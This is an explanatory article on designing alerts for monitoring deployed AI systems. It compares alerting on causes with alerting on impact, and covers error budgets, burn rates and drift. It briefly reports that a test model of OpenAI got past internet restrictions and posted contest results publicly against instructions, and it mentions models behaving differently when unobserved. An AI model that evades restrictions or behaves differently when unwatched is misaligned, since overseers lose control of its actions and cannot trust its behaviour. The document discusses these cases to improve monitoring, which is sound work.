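# Alert design for monitoring deployed AI systems: alerting on causes, alerting on impact, and making alerts actionable

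## What an alert is, and which signals a deployed AI system provides

Alert design is deciding when automated monitoring should notify a person, which person, and how urgently. Website operators worked on this problem long before modern AI. It matters for AI now because organisations run fraud detectors, chat assistants and agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) at volumes too large for staff to watch.

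A deployed system, meaning one in real use, constantly records data about itself, including which requests came in, how long each took, and which version of the model answered. Engineers call these records telemetry. People don't read most of them and shouldn't, but a small part should reach someone quickly. The people who build monitoring disagree about which part. Some want alerts on suspected causes of trouble, such as a shift in what users ask or an odd action by an agent. Others would wait for impact, such as wrong answers, failed tasks, or injured users. A third group uses both kinds and gives them different urgency.

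### From log entry to action

Suppose an online shop's chat assistant holds 1,000,000 conversations a day, and the shop's target is that at most 0.5% of them contain a seriously wrong answer. Software engineers call a target for how often a service must succeed over a period a service-level objective. The number of failures it allows in that period is the error budget, here 5,000 bad conversations a day. To check whether the assistant is meeting the target, the shop has people review 1,000 randomly chosen conversations a day. On a day when the assistant exactly meets the target, the reviewers can expect to find about five of the 5,000 bad conversations, because the other 4,995 or so are not in the sample.

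An alert is an automated notice that a person should look at something or do something. Suppose a shop's AI assistant answers customers' questions by searching the shop's documents, and somebody moves a folder. The assistant's search for the return policy now finds nothing, and it tells a customer she has sixty days to return a pair of shoes when the rule is thirty. The software logs the time, the model version, the search and its empty result. That entry alone means little, since some searches come up empty every day. A second program uses such entries to calculate a metric, the share of searches in the last ten minutes that returned nothing. A detector, often just a one-line rule, compares the metric with a threshold. If the share is normally 2% and the threshold is 6%, a reading of 9% triggers an alert to the engineer on duty, who then needs to find the folder and put it back.

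Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter from the company's book on running large services, distinguishes alerts by where they arrive. A page goes to someone's pager or phone and interrupts them immediately, at any hour. A ticket waits in a queue for working hours. GitLab's *An impatient SRE's guide to deleting alerts* (an SRE, or site reliability engineer, keeps a service running) recommends tickets for expiring security certificates and filling disks, which someone has to deal with but which can wait a day or two until they reach a critical point. A dashboard, which is a screen of summary charts, is not an alert because it doesn't notify anyone. Google's teams avoid having anyone stare at a screen to catch problems.

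An alert is actionable if its recipient can and should do something specific about it now. The engineer's alert is actionable if she has permission to restore the folder. If she doesn't, she has to escalate the alert, which means passing it to someone with more expertise or authority. Alerts that don't lead to action cause alert fatigue, in which people respond less and less as alerts become frequent, repeated or false.

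A detector can be judged by its precision, sensitivity and false positive rate. Suppose the empty-search rule runs for a year, or 52,560 ten-minute stretches, and the search tool fails in 20 of them. The rule raises 40 alerts, 10 of which point to a real failure. Its precision, the share of alerts that point to a real problem, is 25%. Its sensitivity, the share of real problems that raise an alert, is 50%. The other 30 alerts came from the 52,540 harmless stretches, so the false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that raise an alert, is about 0.06%. A vendor could truthfully advertise this low rate even though three in four alerts waste the engineer's time.

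### Causes, impacts and "symptoms"

A cause-based alert fires on a condition that may lead to harm, such as the moved folder or the empty searches. An impact-based alert fires on harm or failure that users or third parties already experience, such as the wrong return deadline, which is at least the start of the harm. The definition includes third parties because an agent can damage the systems of people who have never used it.

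The distinction between causes and impact comes from software operations, where engineers call impact a "symptom". Ewaschuk described it in *My Philosophy on Alerting* after seven years of on-call work for a range of services. He argued that users care whether their queries fail, not whether a database server is down. His essay became the basis of Google's chapter, which frames the distinction as two questions, what is broken and why. Prometheus' *Alerting*, a monitoring tool's advice page, still refers readers to Ewaschuk's essay and recommends having few alerts and basing them on symptoms associated with "end-user pain".

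Whether a problem is a symptom or a cause depends on who is looking at it. In Google's example, slow database reads are a symptom to the engineers who run the database, but a cause to the engineers who run the website on top of it, who see a slow site as the symptom. Similarly, the shop's document search team would treat empty results as a failure of its own service, whereas the assistant's team would treat them as one possible reason for bad answers. Arguments about whether an alert is cause-based can therefore continue unresolved until the parties agree on whose point of view to use. For an AI system, the sensible choice is the point of view of the people who use it and the people its actions affect, which makes an empty search a cause.

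### Why a failing AI system can look healthy

A web server that cannot answer a request returns an error code, which a program can count. But the assistant that invented a sixty-day deadline returned HTTP 200, the code for success. Google's chapter lists a success code with the wrong content as a kind of error, and states that only end-to-end tests, which exercise the whole service as a user would, can detect it. This is the typical failure for AI systems, whereas it is one of several kinds on an ordinary website.

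Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) write in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* that these systems "fail silently", by making wrong decisions instead of crashing. They held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners at six organisations in banking, financial and industrial technology, and e-commerce. Five of the groups relied on people's informal judgement to tell whether outputs were correct, and one participant said, "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool". Judging an output requires knowing the ground truth, which is the correct answer or real outcome, and operators often learn it late or never.

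Outputs also vary from run to run. Some of this is deliberate, since a language model normally picks each next word at random from a list of likely ones. But some variation remains even when an engineer sets the "temperature", which controls this randomness, to zero so that the model always takes the most likely word. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this remaining variation to the order in which computers add numbers. Computers round, so the order can change the result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is, and a different batch size can change the order of addition. The resulting tiny difference can change the choice of one word, after which the outputs diverge.

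The blog post *The hidden math bug that makes AI unpredictable* reports that when Thinking Machines sent 1,000 identical requests to one large model, it got 80 different answers, which agreed only for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words). *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of processors also affect the answers, and that the rounding differences can change accuracy in models that reason at length.

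A detector therefore has to compare rates over many answers with their usual variation, rather than treat one changed answer as a fault. The shop's reviewers have the same problem on a small scale. If their daily sample contains five bad conversations on average, seven on Monday and three on Tuesday would be normal.

### What practitioners lack

The United States' standards agency, NIST, has tried to find out how organisations cope. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST publication of March 2026 with the number AI 800-4, draw on three workshops from April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. One workshop brought together 33 experts from federal agencies, another 26 from universities, civil society and industry, and the largest 157 members of a NIST consortium. (Rao and colleagues give the total as over 250, although these counts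 add up to 216.) Two reviewers sorted what participants had said into six categories of monitoring:

- functionality: does the system continue to work as intended?
- operations: does its infrastructure give consistent service?
- human factors: is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good?
- security: can it withstand attack and misuse?
- compliance: does it adhere to laws and directives?
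- large-scale impacts: does it promote human flourishing?

These categories divide monitoring by subject, so they don't determine whether to alert on causes or impacts. The functionality category, for example, includes both a shift in incoming data (a possible cause) and a fall in correct answers (an impact).

Several of the complaints concern different steps between log entry and action. Participants thought that organisations underuse the telemetry they already have, especially as a way to learn how people use a system. They also asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and they wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a correction or a review. Without a baseline, the shop's engineer cannot tell whether 9% empty searches is normal or a serious problem. One participant found it unclear what the plan is once an anomaly turns up. Without a plan, an organisation that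 detects anomalies well may still lack actionable alerts.

This evidence is only suggestive. The participants are anonymous, the quotations come from notes, and the publication gives no count of how many people shared each complaint. The remark about telemetry is more or less the only one of its kind. The problems are real for somebody, but how common they are is unknown.

### The signals, in order of distance from harm

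Operators can watch more than telemetry. The table starts with the signals furthest from harm and ends with documented harm. The times are rough and depend on the system.

| Signal | What it shows | When it arrives | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure metrics | Speed, traffic, error codes, load | Seconds | Wrong answers that arrive promptly |
| Inputs | Missing, malformed or unfamiliar data and questions | Seconds to hours | Whether the change makes answers worse |
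| Model internals and written reasoning | What the model computes or writes on its way to an answer | During the task or minutes after | Considerations that the model never writes down |
| Tool calls | What an agent does: searches, edits, commands | During the task or minutes after | Why it does so; errors in plain text answers |
| Scored outputs | Answers that a classifier or a second model rates as bad | Seconds to hours | Mistakes that the scorer cannot recognise |
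| Fixed test sets, re-run on the live system | Whether known questions still get good answers | After each run | Anything outside the test set |
| User reactions and complaints | Failures that users notice | Minutes to weeks | Failures that users do not notice or report |
| Real outcomes | Whether an answer or decision proved right | Days to years, or never | What would have happened otherwise |
| Incident reports | Harm that someone thought worth recording | Weeks or months | Small, scattered or unreported harm |

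Google recommends four "golden signals" for monitoring infrastructure: latency (how long a request takes), traffic, errors and saturation (how full the service is). These signals are easy to collect, and they sometimes reveal problems outside the infrastructure. A participant in one of Leest and colleagues' groups noticed that a model was handling far fewer requests than usual, and discovered that one of its input fields had been arriving empty from an upstream source.

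Monitoring the inputs directly would have caught that fault sooner. Five of the seven groups did this as the model received its data. They counted missing values, tracked minimums and maximums, and compared the overall distribution with an earlier one. Such comparisons are meant to detect drift, a change over time in the inputs a model receives or in how inputs relate to correct outputs. A chat assistant takes free text, so its operator would instead track the topics, languages or length of questions. In both cases the signal comes early but is ambiguous. For example, a sudden increase in questions about returns may come from a faulty batch of shoes or from the usual rise in returns in January.

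Model internals are the numbers inside the network as it computes an answer. Whoever runs the model can record them, but a customer who rents access usually cannot. Written reasoning is easier to inspect. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues that monitoring these steps for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. OpenAI monitors the reasoning of the coding agents its own staff use. According to IT Brief Australia, its monitor, which runs on the company's GPT-5.4 Thinking model, examines both reasoning and tool use within 30 minutes of the end of an interaction, assigns a category and a severity, and alerts a team to suspicious cases. That is quick for a review, but too late to stop the agent's actions during the interaction.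 Rao and colleagues also cite a concern from the research literature that a model may appear cooperative when it is monitored and behave otherwise when the risk of detection is low.

Tool calls record what an agent did, whatever it wrote about its reasons. They don't fit neatly into the table's order, because a call that deletes a customer's files is already the harm. More often, the evidence is a pattern across many calls. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, complained that it had become worse. Stella Laurenzo published an outside audit of 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls. According to InfoQ (2026), the audit found that the agent had moved from researching first towards editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's own account does not verify all her claims. The audit was also retrospective,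 and finding such a pattern in past calls is easier than writing a rule that would have caught it that week.

Most machine-learning teams monitor their models' outputs. Six of Leest and colleagues' seven groups tracked the distribution of their models' predictions, more than tracked any other signal. One team knew that about 5% of its cases should come out positive, so a jump to 20% would mean that something was wrong with either the population or the model. Free text has no such simple rate, so operators use a classifier (a model trained to sort text into categories) or ask a second language model to grade the answer. Cruder checks are also useful. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that in August 2025 a misconfigured server made some Claude models insert Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. The company has since added tests for unexpected characters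 to its deployment process. Such tests would miss a wrong answer in fluent English, such as "sixty days" for the returns period. To catch that error, the grader would need the shop's returns policy.

A fixed test set avoids this problem because it comes with known answers. However, it has to run on the system that users actually reach, and it has to contain the kind of question that goes wrong. Anthropic had trouble with both requirements. In another of the 2025 faults, a routing error sent 0.8% of requests for one model to the wrong servers, and after an unrelated change the share rose to 16% in the worst hour. The company's evaluations missed the decline that users reported, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic then planned to run quality tests continuously on its production systems. Even with those tests, the early stage would have been hard to detect,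 because at 0.8% only about four questions in a test of 500 would go through the fault. The 2026 trouble with Claude Code had more to do with coverage. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction to keep replies short that caused no visible loss of quality in several weeks of internal testing. Engineers found a 3% drop on one evaluation only after the release, when they tried a broader set.

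User reports alerted the company to the problem in both episodes. Anthropic says that both times it had trouble at first distinguishing these reports from normal variation in feedback. In 2025, complaints began in early August, but the investigation opened only late in the month. Asking users for feedback more often may not help much. A participant in the NIST workshops expected people to ignore pop-up surveys, or only unhappy users to answer them. Users can also complain only about problems they notice, and the customer with the shoes is satisfied with her answer until day 31.

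Her visit to the returns desk is a real outcome, and it settles the question as no grader can. Four of Leest and colleagues' groups tracked outcomes such as sales or prevented losses, but had trouble connecting changes in those figures to changes in the model because so much else changed at the same time. A system's own actions can also hide the outcome. If a hospital steps in early for every patient whom a model marks as likely to be readmitted, nobody learns which of them would have stayed well without the extra care. Some teams keep a control group for which the model makes predictions but the organisation does not act on them. Others told Leest and colleagues that they could not do this because of regulation or business risk.

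The last signal is incident reports. Public databases of AI incidents each apply their own criteria, and workshop participants complained to NIST that what gets recorded depends heavily on news coverage. They were also unsure where to report bad behaviour by a model, as opposed to a conventional security flaw. Incident reports suit a single serious event better than the kind of harm Rao and colleagues describe, which is spread over thousands of people and may be impossible to observe in any one of them. If an AI system gave several thousand shoppers the wrong returns deadline over a month, each would lose the price of a pair of shoes, and the harm would probably never appear in an incident database.

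## The case for alerting on impact

Engineers who favor alerting on impact want a monitor to interrupt someone only when something is harming users or is about to. Ewaschuk, whose essay contains most of their arguments, asked that pages be "urgent, important, actionable, and real". Before he added a rule that could page someone, he asked whether it would detect a problem that no other rule detected and that users would notice, now or soon. He also asked whether the recipient could act on the alert, whether the work could wait until morning, and whether people would learn to ignore the alert because they knew it was harmless.

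### Why one impact alert can replace many cause alerts

The shop's assistant might give the wrong returns deadline because somebody moved a folder, the policy document is out of date, or an engineer edited the assistant's instructions badly. A team that alerts on causes needs a rule for each of these, and will still miss any cause it did not think of. An alert on the share of wrong answers covers all of them. In 2025, a misconfigured server put Thai characters into Claude's replies. Few teams would have written a rule for that cause, but users could see the characters.

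The team therefore needs the impact alert anyway, and Ewaschuk argued that adding a cause alert is redundant. Engineers have to tune both alerts, and they either receive two alerts for one problem or write dependency rules, such as one that silences the alert about a slow website when the database is already known to be slow. Google has had only limited success with such rules because its engineers keep rebuilding the infrastructure that the rules describe.

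Cause alerts also fire on conditions that don't affect users. A database server may be unreachable because engineers are replacing it, or another server may take over so quickly that no request fails. The shop's search could return nothing while the assistant correctly tells customers it doesn't know and passes them to staff. Engineers can write an exception for each case, but Ewaschuk thought this added tuning and confusion for no benefit.

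He wanted engineers to measure impact close to the user. A server between users and the rest of the system records a failure only if retries and backups have not already fixed it. Software in the user's browser is closer still, but it also picks up slow home connections, which the operator cannot fix. For the shop's assistant, the natural place to measure is the final answer, after every search, retry and filter.

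An impact alert shows that answers are wrong but not why. For this reason, Majors, Fong-Jones and Miranda (2026), in *Observability Engineering, 2nd Edition*, consider alerts built on simple metrics "not actionable" and favour detailed records of individual events. Ewaschuk's remedy was to keep useful cause rules but stop them from paging anyone. In his example, a page reports that 10.7% of responses in the last three minutes were errors, then lists the cause rules firing at the same time, including one for a failed part of the user database. The engineer can see where to look first, and a badly tuned cause rule adds a line to the page but doesn't wake her. Google now automates some of this work. In *AI in SRE*, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues describe a system that intercepts an alert and takes about two minutes to collect recent changes, related anomalies and similar past incidents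 for the engineer.

Ewaschuk also wanted teams to track every alert and its outcome. He considered an alert broken if it was right less than half the time, and thought that one that was wrong even 10% of the time deserved attention. By this standard, the shop's empty-search rule, with a precision of 25%, should not page anyone. He allowed exceptions, chiefly for problems that users feel only once it is too late to act. He called his advice aspirational and based it on his own experience rather than on measurements.

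### How the advice spread

Google's chapter tells teams to put much more effort into catching symptoms than causes, and to worry only about causes that are very definite and very imminent.

Prometheus's guidance is not to page anyone when a component is slow but users still get a fast response, and to leave some slack for brief blips. Teams may also need separate alerts for rare types of request, because the many ordinary requests can hide their failures. Suppose one in a thousand customers has a latex allergy and asks the shop's assistant whether a shoe contains latex. If the assistant gets all of these questions wrong, the overall share of bad answers rises by only 0.1 percentage points.

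In *Why Focus on Symptoms, Not Causes?*, Eidelman (2022) proposed a provocative test for a team: "Starting tomorrow, turn off all alerts except for user-facing symptoms. Any objections?" He expected the objections to reveal missing backups and gaps in monitoring, but he did not recommend making the change overnight. He answered the complaint that waiting for symptoms is reactive by arguing that engineers who know how a cause leads to harm should automate the response, so that no person has to watch for it. This works only where a safe automatic response exists. Eidelman also accepted that teams still need early warning when they are running out of capacity.

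Alerts tied to a service target can still be too frequent. Google's team for Bigtable, a storage service, once had a target for average performance. Engineers received an email when the service came close to missing the target and a page when it did miss. The slowest 5% of requests dominated the average, which triggered so many alerts that the team often overlooked the problems that affected users. The team temporarily lowered the target, turned off the emails, and used the time saved to fix the underlying faults.

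### Turning a target into an alert

Google's *Alerting on SLOs* (service-level objectives), a chapter from a companion workbook, explains how to alert only when a service is in real danger of missing its target. The shop's target of at most 0.5% bad conversations allows 150,000 of them out of 30 million over 30 days, which is its error budget.

The simplest rule would alert whenever at least 0.5% of the answers in the last ten minutes were bad. It would catch every serious problem but also many trivial ones, since ten minutes at 0.5% uses up only about 35 of the 150,000 bad answers the target allows. Google calculates that such a rule could fire 144 times a day, every day, while the service still met its target.

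Engineers could average over 36 hours instead. The alert would then indicate a larger problem, but after a total failure it would keep firing for a day and a half, even after the repair. They could also require the problem to last an hour before the alert fires. Engineers would then learn of a total failure no sooner than a slight one, and the hour would start over whenever the service briefly recovered. In Google's example, a service that fails completely for five minutes in every ten never triggers an alert that requires a problem to last ten minutes without a break.

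Google's solution is to alert on how fast the service is spending its budget. The burn rate is the observed failure rate divided by the allowed rate:

burn rate = share of answers that are bad ÷ 0.5%

At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts 30 days, and at 2 it lasts 15 days. If every answer is bad, the burn rate is 200 and the budget lasts 3.6 hours. Since 30 days contain 720 hours, a burn rate of 14.4 uses 14.4 ÷ 720, or 2%, of the budget in one hour. At that rate, 7.2% of the shop's answers are bad, which is 3,000 of the roughly 41,700 conversations in that hour.

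A single threshold leaves a gap below it. If a team alerts only when the burn rate over an hour exceeds 36, a steady burn rate of 35 never triggers an alert, although it exhausts the budget in less than a day. Google therefore recommends four rules as a starting point. Applied to the shop, they are:

| Burn rate | Bad answers | Long window | Short window | Budget spent over the long window | Alert |
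|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.4 | 7.2% | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 2% (3,000 conversations) | Page |
| 6 | 3% | 6 hours | 30 minutes | 5% (7,500) | Page |
| 3 | 1.5% | 24 hours | 2 hours | 10% (15,000) | Ticket |
| 1 | 0.5% | 3 days | 6 hours | 10% (15,000) | Ticket |

At a burn rate of 14.4 the budget would run out in about two days, and at 6 in five days, so these rules page someone. At the lower rates the budget would last at least ten days, which leaves time to handle a ticket during working hours.

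An alert fires only if the burn rate exceeds the threshold over both the long and the short window. The long window filters out small problems, and the short window stops the alert soon after a repair. Suppose a faulty instruction makes 15% of the assistant's answers wrong, and the rest are correct. The one-hour average passes 7.2% after 29 minutes, which triggers the page. An engineer removes the instruction an hour after the fault began. The one-hour average stays above 7.2% for another 31 minutes, so a rule that used only the long window would keep firing for that time. The five-minute average drops below 7.2% within three minutes of the repair.

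If every answer were wrong instead of 15%, the page would go out after about four minutes. In both cases, about 3,000 conversations would already have gone wrong, because the rule fires only once failed conversations have used 2% of the budget.

Google's method has become a standard feature of monitoring tools. Splunk's *Burn rate alerts* documentation, for example, makes the short window a twelfth of the long one, as Google does. On its web page for the completely rewritten second edition of *Site Reliability Engineering*, Google still refers readers to the workbook chapter for practical alerting.

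### Weichbrodt's version for machine learning

These methods only work if somebody can count the failures. Weichbrodt (2023) suggested a way to count them for machine-learning models in *Symptom-based alerting for machine learning*, a talk at the reliability engineers' conference SREcon. She had run more than 30 such models and had seen many fail silently. In one case, a fraud model's input changed from seconds to milliseconds. In another, a field that engineers used for filtering went from 80% filled to 20%. She said that such failures cost companies more money than most model improvements bring in.

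Weichbrodt objected that much machine learning monitoring concentrated on inputs, even though outputs are what affect users. She advised teams to start with the effect on the user and work backwards.

Weichbrodt's highest priority was to keep calculating, on live traffic, the same quality measures that engineers use when training a model. For example, a food delivery company learns the true delivery time about an hour after predicting it. It can store both numbers, regularly compute the average error, and alert when the error is too large. Weichbrodt gave equal priority to what she called stakeholder fears. The team asks the people who depend on the model what they most want to avoid, and turns each fear into a metric. In a project on loan rejections, people feared that the model would reject applicants unfairly, so the team set an alert for precision below 95%. They also feared that it would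 slow down applications, so the team set a response-time limit that 95% of requests had to meet.

The alert on unfair rejections is hard to build. Precision here is presumably the share of rejections that were correct, and a lender doesn't normally find out whether someone it rejected would have repaid. Weichbrodt warned about this problem with customers rejected for suspected fraud. The lender could have staff re-examine a sample of rejections, but that would measure how often the staff agreed with the decisions rather than whether the applicants would have repaid.

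When the correct answers arrive late or never, Weichbrodt recommended monitoring the distribution of final responses, after any business rules have changed the model's output. Simple measures include the median and the share of empty responses. A more general measure, D1, adds up the absolute differences between two distributions. Suppose the shop's assistant normally answers 70% of questions, passes 20% to staff, and says it doesn't know in 10% of cases. If today's figures are 60%, 20% and 20%, the differences are 10, 0 and 10 percentage points, and D1 is 0.2. Teams can also invent rough indicators that fall when quality falls. For a personalised home page, she suggested checking how high up the page a user's favourite section appears.

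She gave inputs the lowest priority and saw them mainly as a way to diagnose problems that output alerts had found. She made an exception for differences between the data a model trained on and the data it now receives, which she thought teams should check first. She quoted a data scientist at a lending company whose new monitoring tool raised several alerts a week about shifted inputs. Most were caused by business changes elsewhere in the company or unexplained changes in the data, and the team did not act on any of them. This is one anecdote, but these are the kind of alerts Ewaschuk wanted to remove.

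Not all of Weichbrodt's output signals are impact alerts as defined here. If a lender advertises to poorer customers, its model may reject more applicants without making more mistakes. A shift in responses is closer to what the user experiences than a shift in inputs, but it is only a sign of possible harm. Weichbrodt accepted this and described such metrics as ways to detect a problem rather than to measure quality.

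### Targets for language-model products

Weichbrodt's slides also included a to-do note to monitor large language models (LLMs). Two years later, *Dashboards & Dragons* (Griffith and Furino, 2025) presented targets for an LLM platform at the financial data company Bloomberg. In one example, 99.9% of requests over a day should produce the first piece of an answer within half a second. Another target was a success rate above 99.9%, where a request succeeded if it did not return a server error. Griffith and Furino recommended using burn rates for alerting. They listed the correctness of answers as a key issue but gave no numerical target for it.

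OpenSearch's *SLOs*, the documentation for an open-source monitoring tool, gives a similar example, in which 99.9% of calls to a generative model should succeed over 28 days. The example also counts a call as successful if it produces no error. Both systems would record the assistant's sixty-day answer as a success, so a team can follow the impact method carefully and still miss wrong answers.

tianpan.co's *What 99.9% Uptime Means When Your Model Is Occasionally Wrong* (2026), a post on an engineering blog, describes this as the mistake most teams make, and recommends choosing a quality measure to suit the task. If a model extracts data from documents, the team can check a sample of the extracted fields against the correct values. If it writes summaries, a second model can score their relevance, with people checking the scores from time to time. tianpan.co's *Agent SLOs Without Ground Truth*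 (2026) adds that the second model should grade answers in the background, so that users don't have to wait for it. The posts offer practical advice, with no test of whether the resulting alerts work.

There is still no settled list of what to measure for AI agents. *AgentSLA* (2025) notes that no quality model exists specifically for them, and proposes an extension of an international software standard and a formal language for specifying targets. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) argues that a service contract for an agent must also state how much uncertainty is tolerable and how the parties will measure how much their checks cover.

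*The CASE Framework* (2026) proposes an error budget for an agent's decisions. A 99% target over 10,000 decisions would allow 100 failures. Failures include hallucinated actions, policy breaches and cost overruns, as well as ordinary software faults. As the budget runs down, the organisation sends more decisions to people for review, and once it is used up, the organisation stops giving agents new freedom. This would connect measured impact directly to a decision about the agent, but the paper describes a design and does not report experience of using it.

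Google also collects impact signals from users' complaints. Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue that unusual system metrics often don't mean users are suffering, since a new feature can look like a fault. Their tool Detectr uses Google's Gemini model to read social media, support requests and forums. It discards irrelevant posts, groups the rest into possible outages, removes unconvincing groups, and prepares reports that can go to the responsible teams. They say it has reduced the impact of outages on customers by hundreds of hours in total. Google produced this figure itself and doesn't give a false alarm rate with it.

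### What the method takes for granted

Burn-rate alerts need an up-to-date failure rate based on enough cases. A website can count every failed request as it happens, but the shop's reviewers check only about 42 conversations an hour, or three or four in five minutes, even if they work around the clock. If 7.2% of all answers were bad, about three in four five-minute windows would still contain no bad answer among those reviewed, so the alert could easily come late.

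Google describes the reverse problem for services with few users. If a service with a 99.9% target receives ten requests an hour, one failure produces a burn rate of 100 over that hour and pages someone immediately. Google suggests combining related services, lowering the target, or adding artificial requests. For the shop, artificial requests would be test questions with known answers, but correct answers to these could hide wrong answers to real customers. A second model could instead grade 5% of conversations, providing about 170 graded answers every five minutes, which is enough to estimate the error rate if the grader is reliable. Grading doesn't help when the harm becomes visible only weeks later.

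According to Google's *Implementing SLOs*, the method also requires everyone with a stake in the target to approve it, and the organisation to commit to using the error budget when making decisions. Without that commitment, the budget is reported but doesn't affect what the organisation does. The *Introduction* to Google's book gives the example of stopping new software releases for the rest of the quarter once the budget has run out.

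Most importantly, an error budget assumes that some failures are tolerable. The *Introduction* argues that 100% is the wrong reliability target for almost everything, with pacemakers and anti-lock brakes as exceptions. Users can't tell a service that works 99.999% of the time from a perfect one, because their own laptops and internet connections fail more often than that. This argument works for a web page that doesn't load, since the user can try again, but not for a wrong answer about a shoe given to a customer with a latex allergy. Her allergic reaction doesn't depend on how reliable her laptop is.

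Alerts also become less useful as the budget shrinks. A service with a target of 99.999% uses up its monthly budget after 26 seconds of total failure, before most alerts could reach anyone. Google advises designing the service so that total failure is very unlikely, for instance by releasing each change to 1% of users first. A change that fails completely for those users would then take 43 minutes to use up the budget. With a budget of zero, the burn rate is undefined, because the formula divides by the allowed failure rate. The team could alert on the first failure, but by then the harm has happened. If the shop instead allowed injuries in 0.001% of conversations, it could injure 300 people a month and still meet its target. If every failure counts the same in a shared budget like the one in *The CASE Framework*, leaking a customer's private data would use up no more of the budget than a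 minor mistake.

Google engineers have come to a similar conclusion. In an article for the computing association USENIX, they write that error budgets worked well for simple web services, but that their products now have "losses that must never occur", such as privacy breaches and lost data. They want to detect the dangerous conditions that come before a loss. Beyer, Jones and colleagues (2026) devote a chapter of *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* to this approach.

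The USENIX article gives an example from 2021. Google had a program that automatically reduced the computing resources reserved for a service if the service wasn't using them. Because of incorrect data, the program calculated far too small a reservation for a critical service. The system delayed the change for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it never notified anyone. The reduction then took effect and caused a major outage. The service was in danger throughout the delay, but an impact alert would not have fired because there was no outage yet.

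## The case for alerting on causes

An impact alert cannot fire until harm has begun. Engineers who favour cause-based alerts want to know earlier, while they can still prevent the harm. Even Ewaschuk listed cases in which engineers should break his rules.

### The exceptions Ewaschuk allowed

The main exception is a resource that is about to run out. Users notice nothing while a disk or a quota (a cap on how much of a service a customer may use) is almost full, and then everything fails at once. Ewaschuk suggested two rules for quotas. The first pages someone if use is above 80% and will reach the limit within four hours at the last hour's rate of growth. The second opens a ticket if use is above 90% and will reach the limit within four days at the last day's rate. He expected the ticket to catch most cases and the page to be a last resort.

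The standard example of alerting on a cause is a disk filling up. *Alerting for Distributed Systems* (Rabenstein, 2016), a talk about the music service SoundCloud, uses it to show why the trend matters more than the level. A traditional rule fires when a disk is 85% full. It fires for a disk that has stood at 86% for a year, although nothing is wrong. Another disk is 64% full and gains nine percentage points an hour, so it will be full in four hours, but the rule won't fire until only an hour and 40 minutes remain. A rule that divides the free space by the rate of growth would alert engineers immediately to the second disk but not to the first.

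Rabenstein's other example is lost redundancy. If a service has one spare server and the spare breaks, users see no difference, but the next breakdown will take the service down. He quoted Google's own chapter, which calls tests from outside the system "fairly useless" for imminent problems.

Ewaschuk also made an exception for causes whose effects are too small to detect, where he thought it might be simplest to alert on the cause. If a service handles a million requests a day and 0.01% of them fail, it has 100 failures a day. A known fault that breaks another 0.001% adds ten. The daily count already varies by about ten, so no alert on failures could pick out the fault, but a rule that checks for the fault directly could.

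### Harm that cannot be undone

An alert can prevent only the harm that would have come after it. When a faulty instruction spoils 15% of the shop's answers, a page after half an hour still protects everyone who asks later that day. But suppose the shop lets an agent manage its customer records, and the agent deletes the only copy or emails it to a stranger. The first failure does all the harm, so even a very fast impact alert can only start the clean-up.

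OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a mild case. OpenAI was testing a model that can work on its own for very long periods, and gave it a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack. The contest's instructions were to post to a public website, and the model followed those instead, after getting past restrictions meant to keep it off the internet. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other entrants had already read it, and six later record-breaking entries cite it. An alert on the publication would have come too late, but the model had spent about an hour looking for a way past the restrictions, and an alert during that hour could have prevented the leak.

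Eidelman's remedy, an automatic response such as blocking the action or keeping a backup, is better where it works. But OpenAI had a block in place, and the model got around it. Blocking also suits actions that are always wrong, whereas most deletions and emails are part of an agent's job. For deletions and emails, a team may prefer an alert when the circumstances look suspicious.

The alert must still reach someone before the agent takes its next step, which may be seconds away. OpenAI has since built a monitor that can pause the session before alerting the user, who can let the model continue if the monitor was mistaken.

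### Harm that nobody reports

Operators learn of harm from a complaint only if the injured person notices the harm, connects it to the AI system and contacts the operator. A loan applicant whom a model wrongly rejects can't know that she would have repaid. Misuse is even harder to detect through complaints, because a person who gets a chat assistant to write fraudulent letters has no reason to complain, and the recipients don't know that an assistant wrote them, let alone which one.

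Lenders have had this problem for decades. A credit model typically predicts whether a customer will default, which often means missing three payments in twelve months. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank that accepts 100 customers with an average predicted default rate of 5%. The bank should expect five defaults, but it can't count them until the year is over. Meanwhile, it can check whether its present customers resemble those in the data used to build the model. If they don't, the bank has reason to doubt the predictions before anyone has defaulted.

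Such a check can also reveal harm to people who would never complain. In another of their examples, a credit model rates anyone with more than two recent credit enquiries as high risk. A new lender enters the market and runs a credit check on everybody for marketing. This adds one enquiry to everyone's file, so the model now rates some people as high risk although nothing else about them has changed. The bank may start turning away good customers. The jump in enquiries is visible at once, but the bank's default figures will not reveal the problem, because people without loans can't default.

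An operator using impact alerts can find common errors without waiting for reports by having staff review a random sample of conversations, but this would miss most rare errors. If one conversation in 100,000 helps somebody commit fraud, the shop's million daily conversations include ten such cases. An automated detector can scan all million, while reviewers who read 1,000 a day would come across one case about every 100 days.

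The argument also implies that it is difficult to check whether cause alerts work when nobody observes the harm they are supposed to predict.

### How drift detectors work

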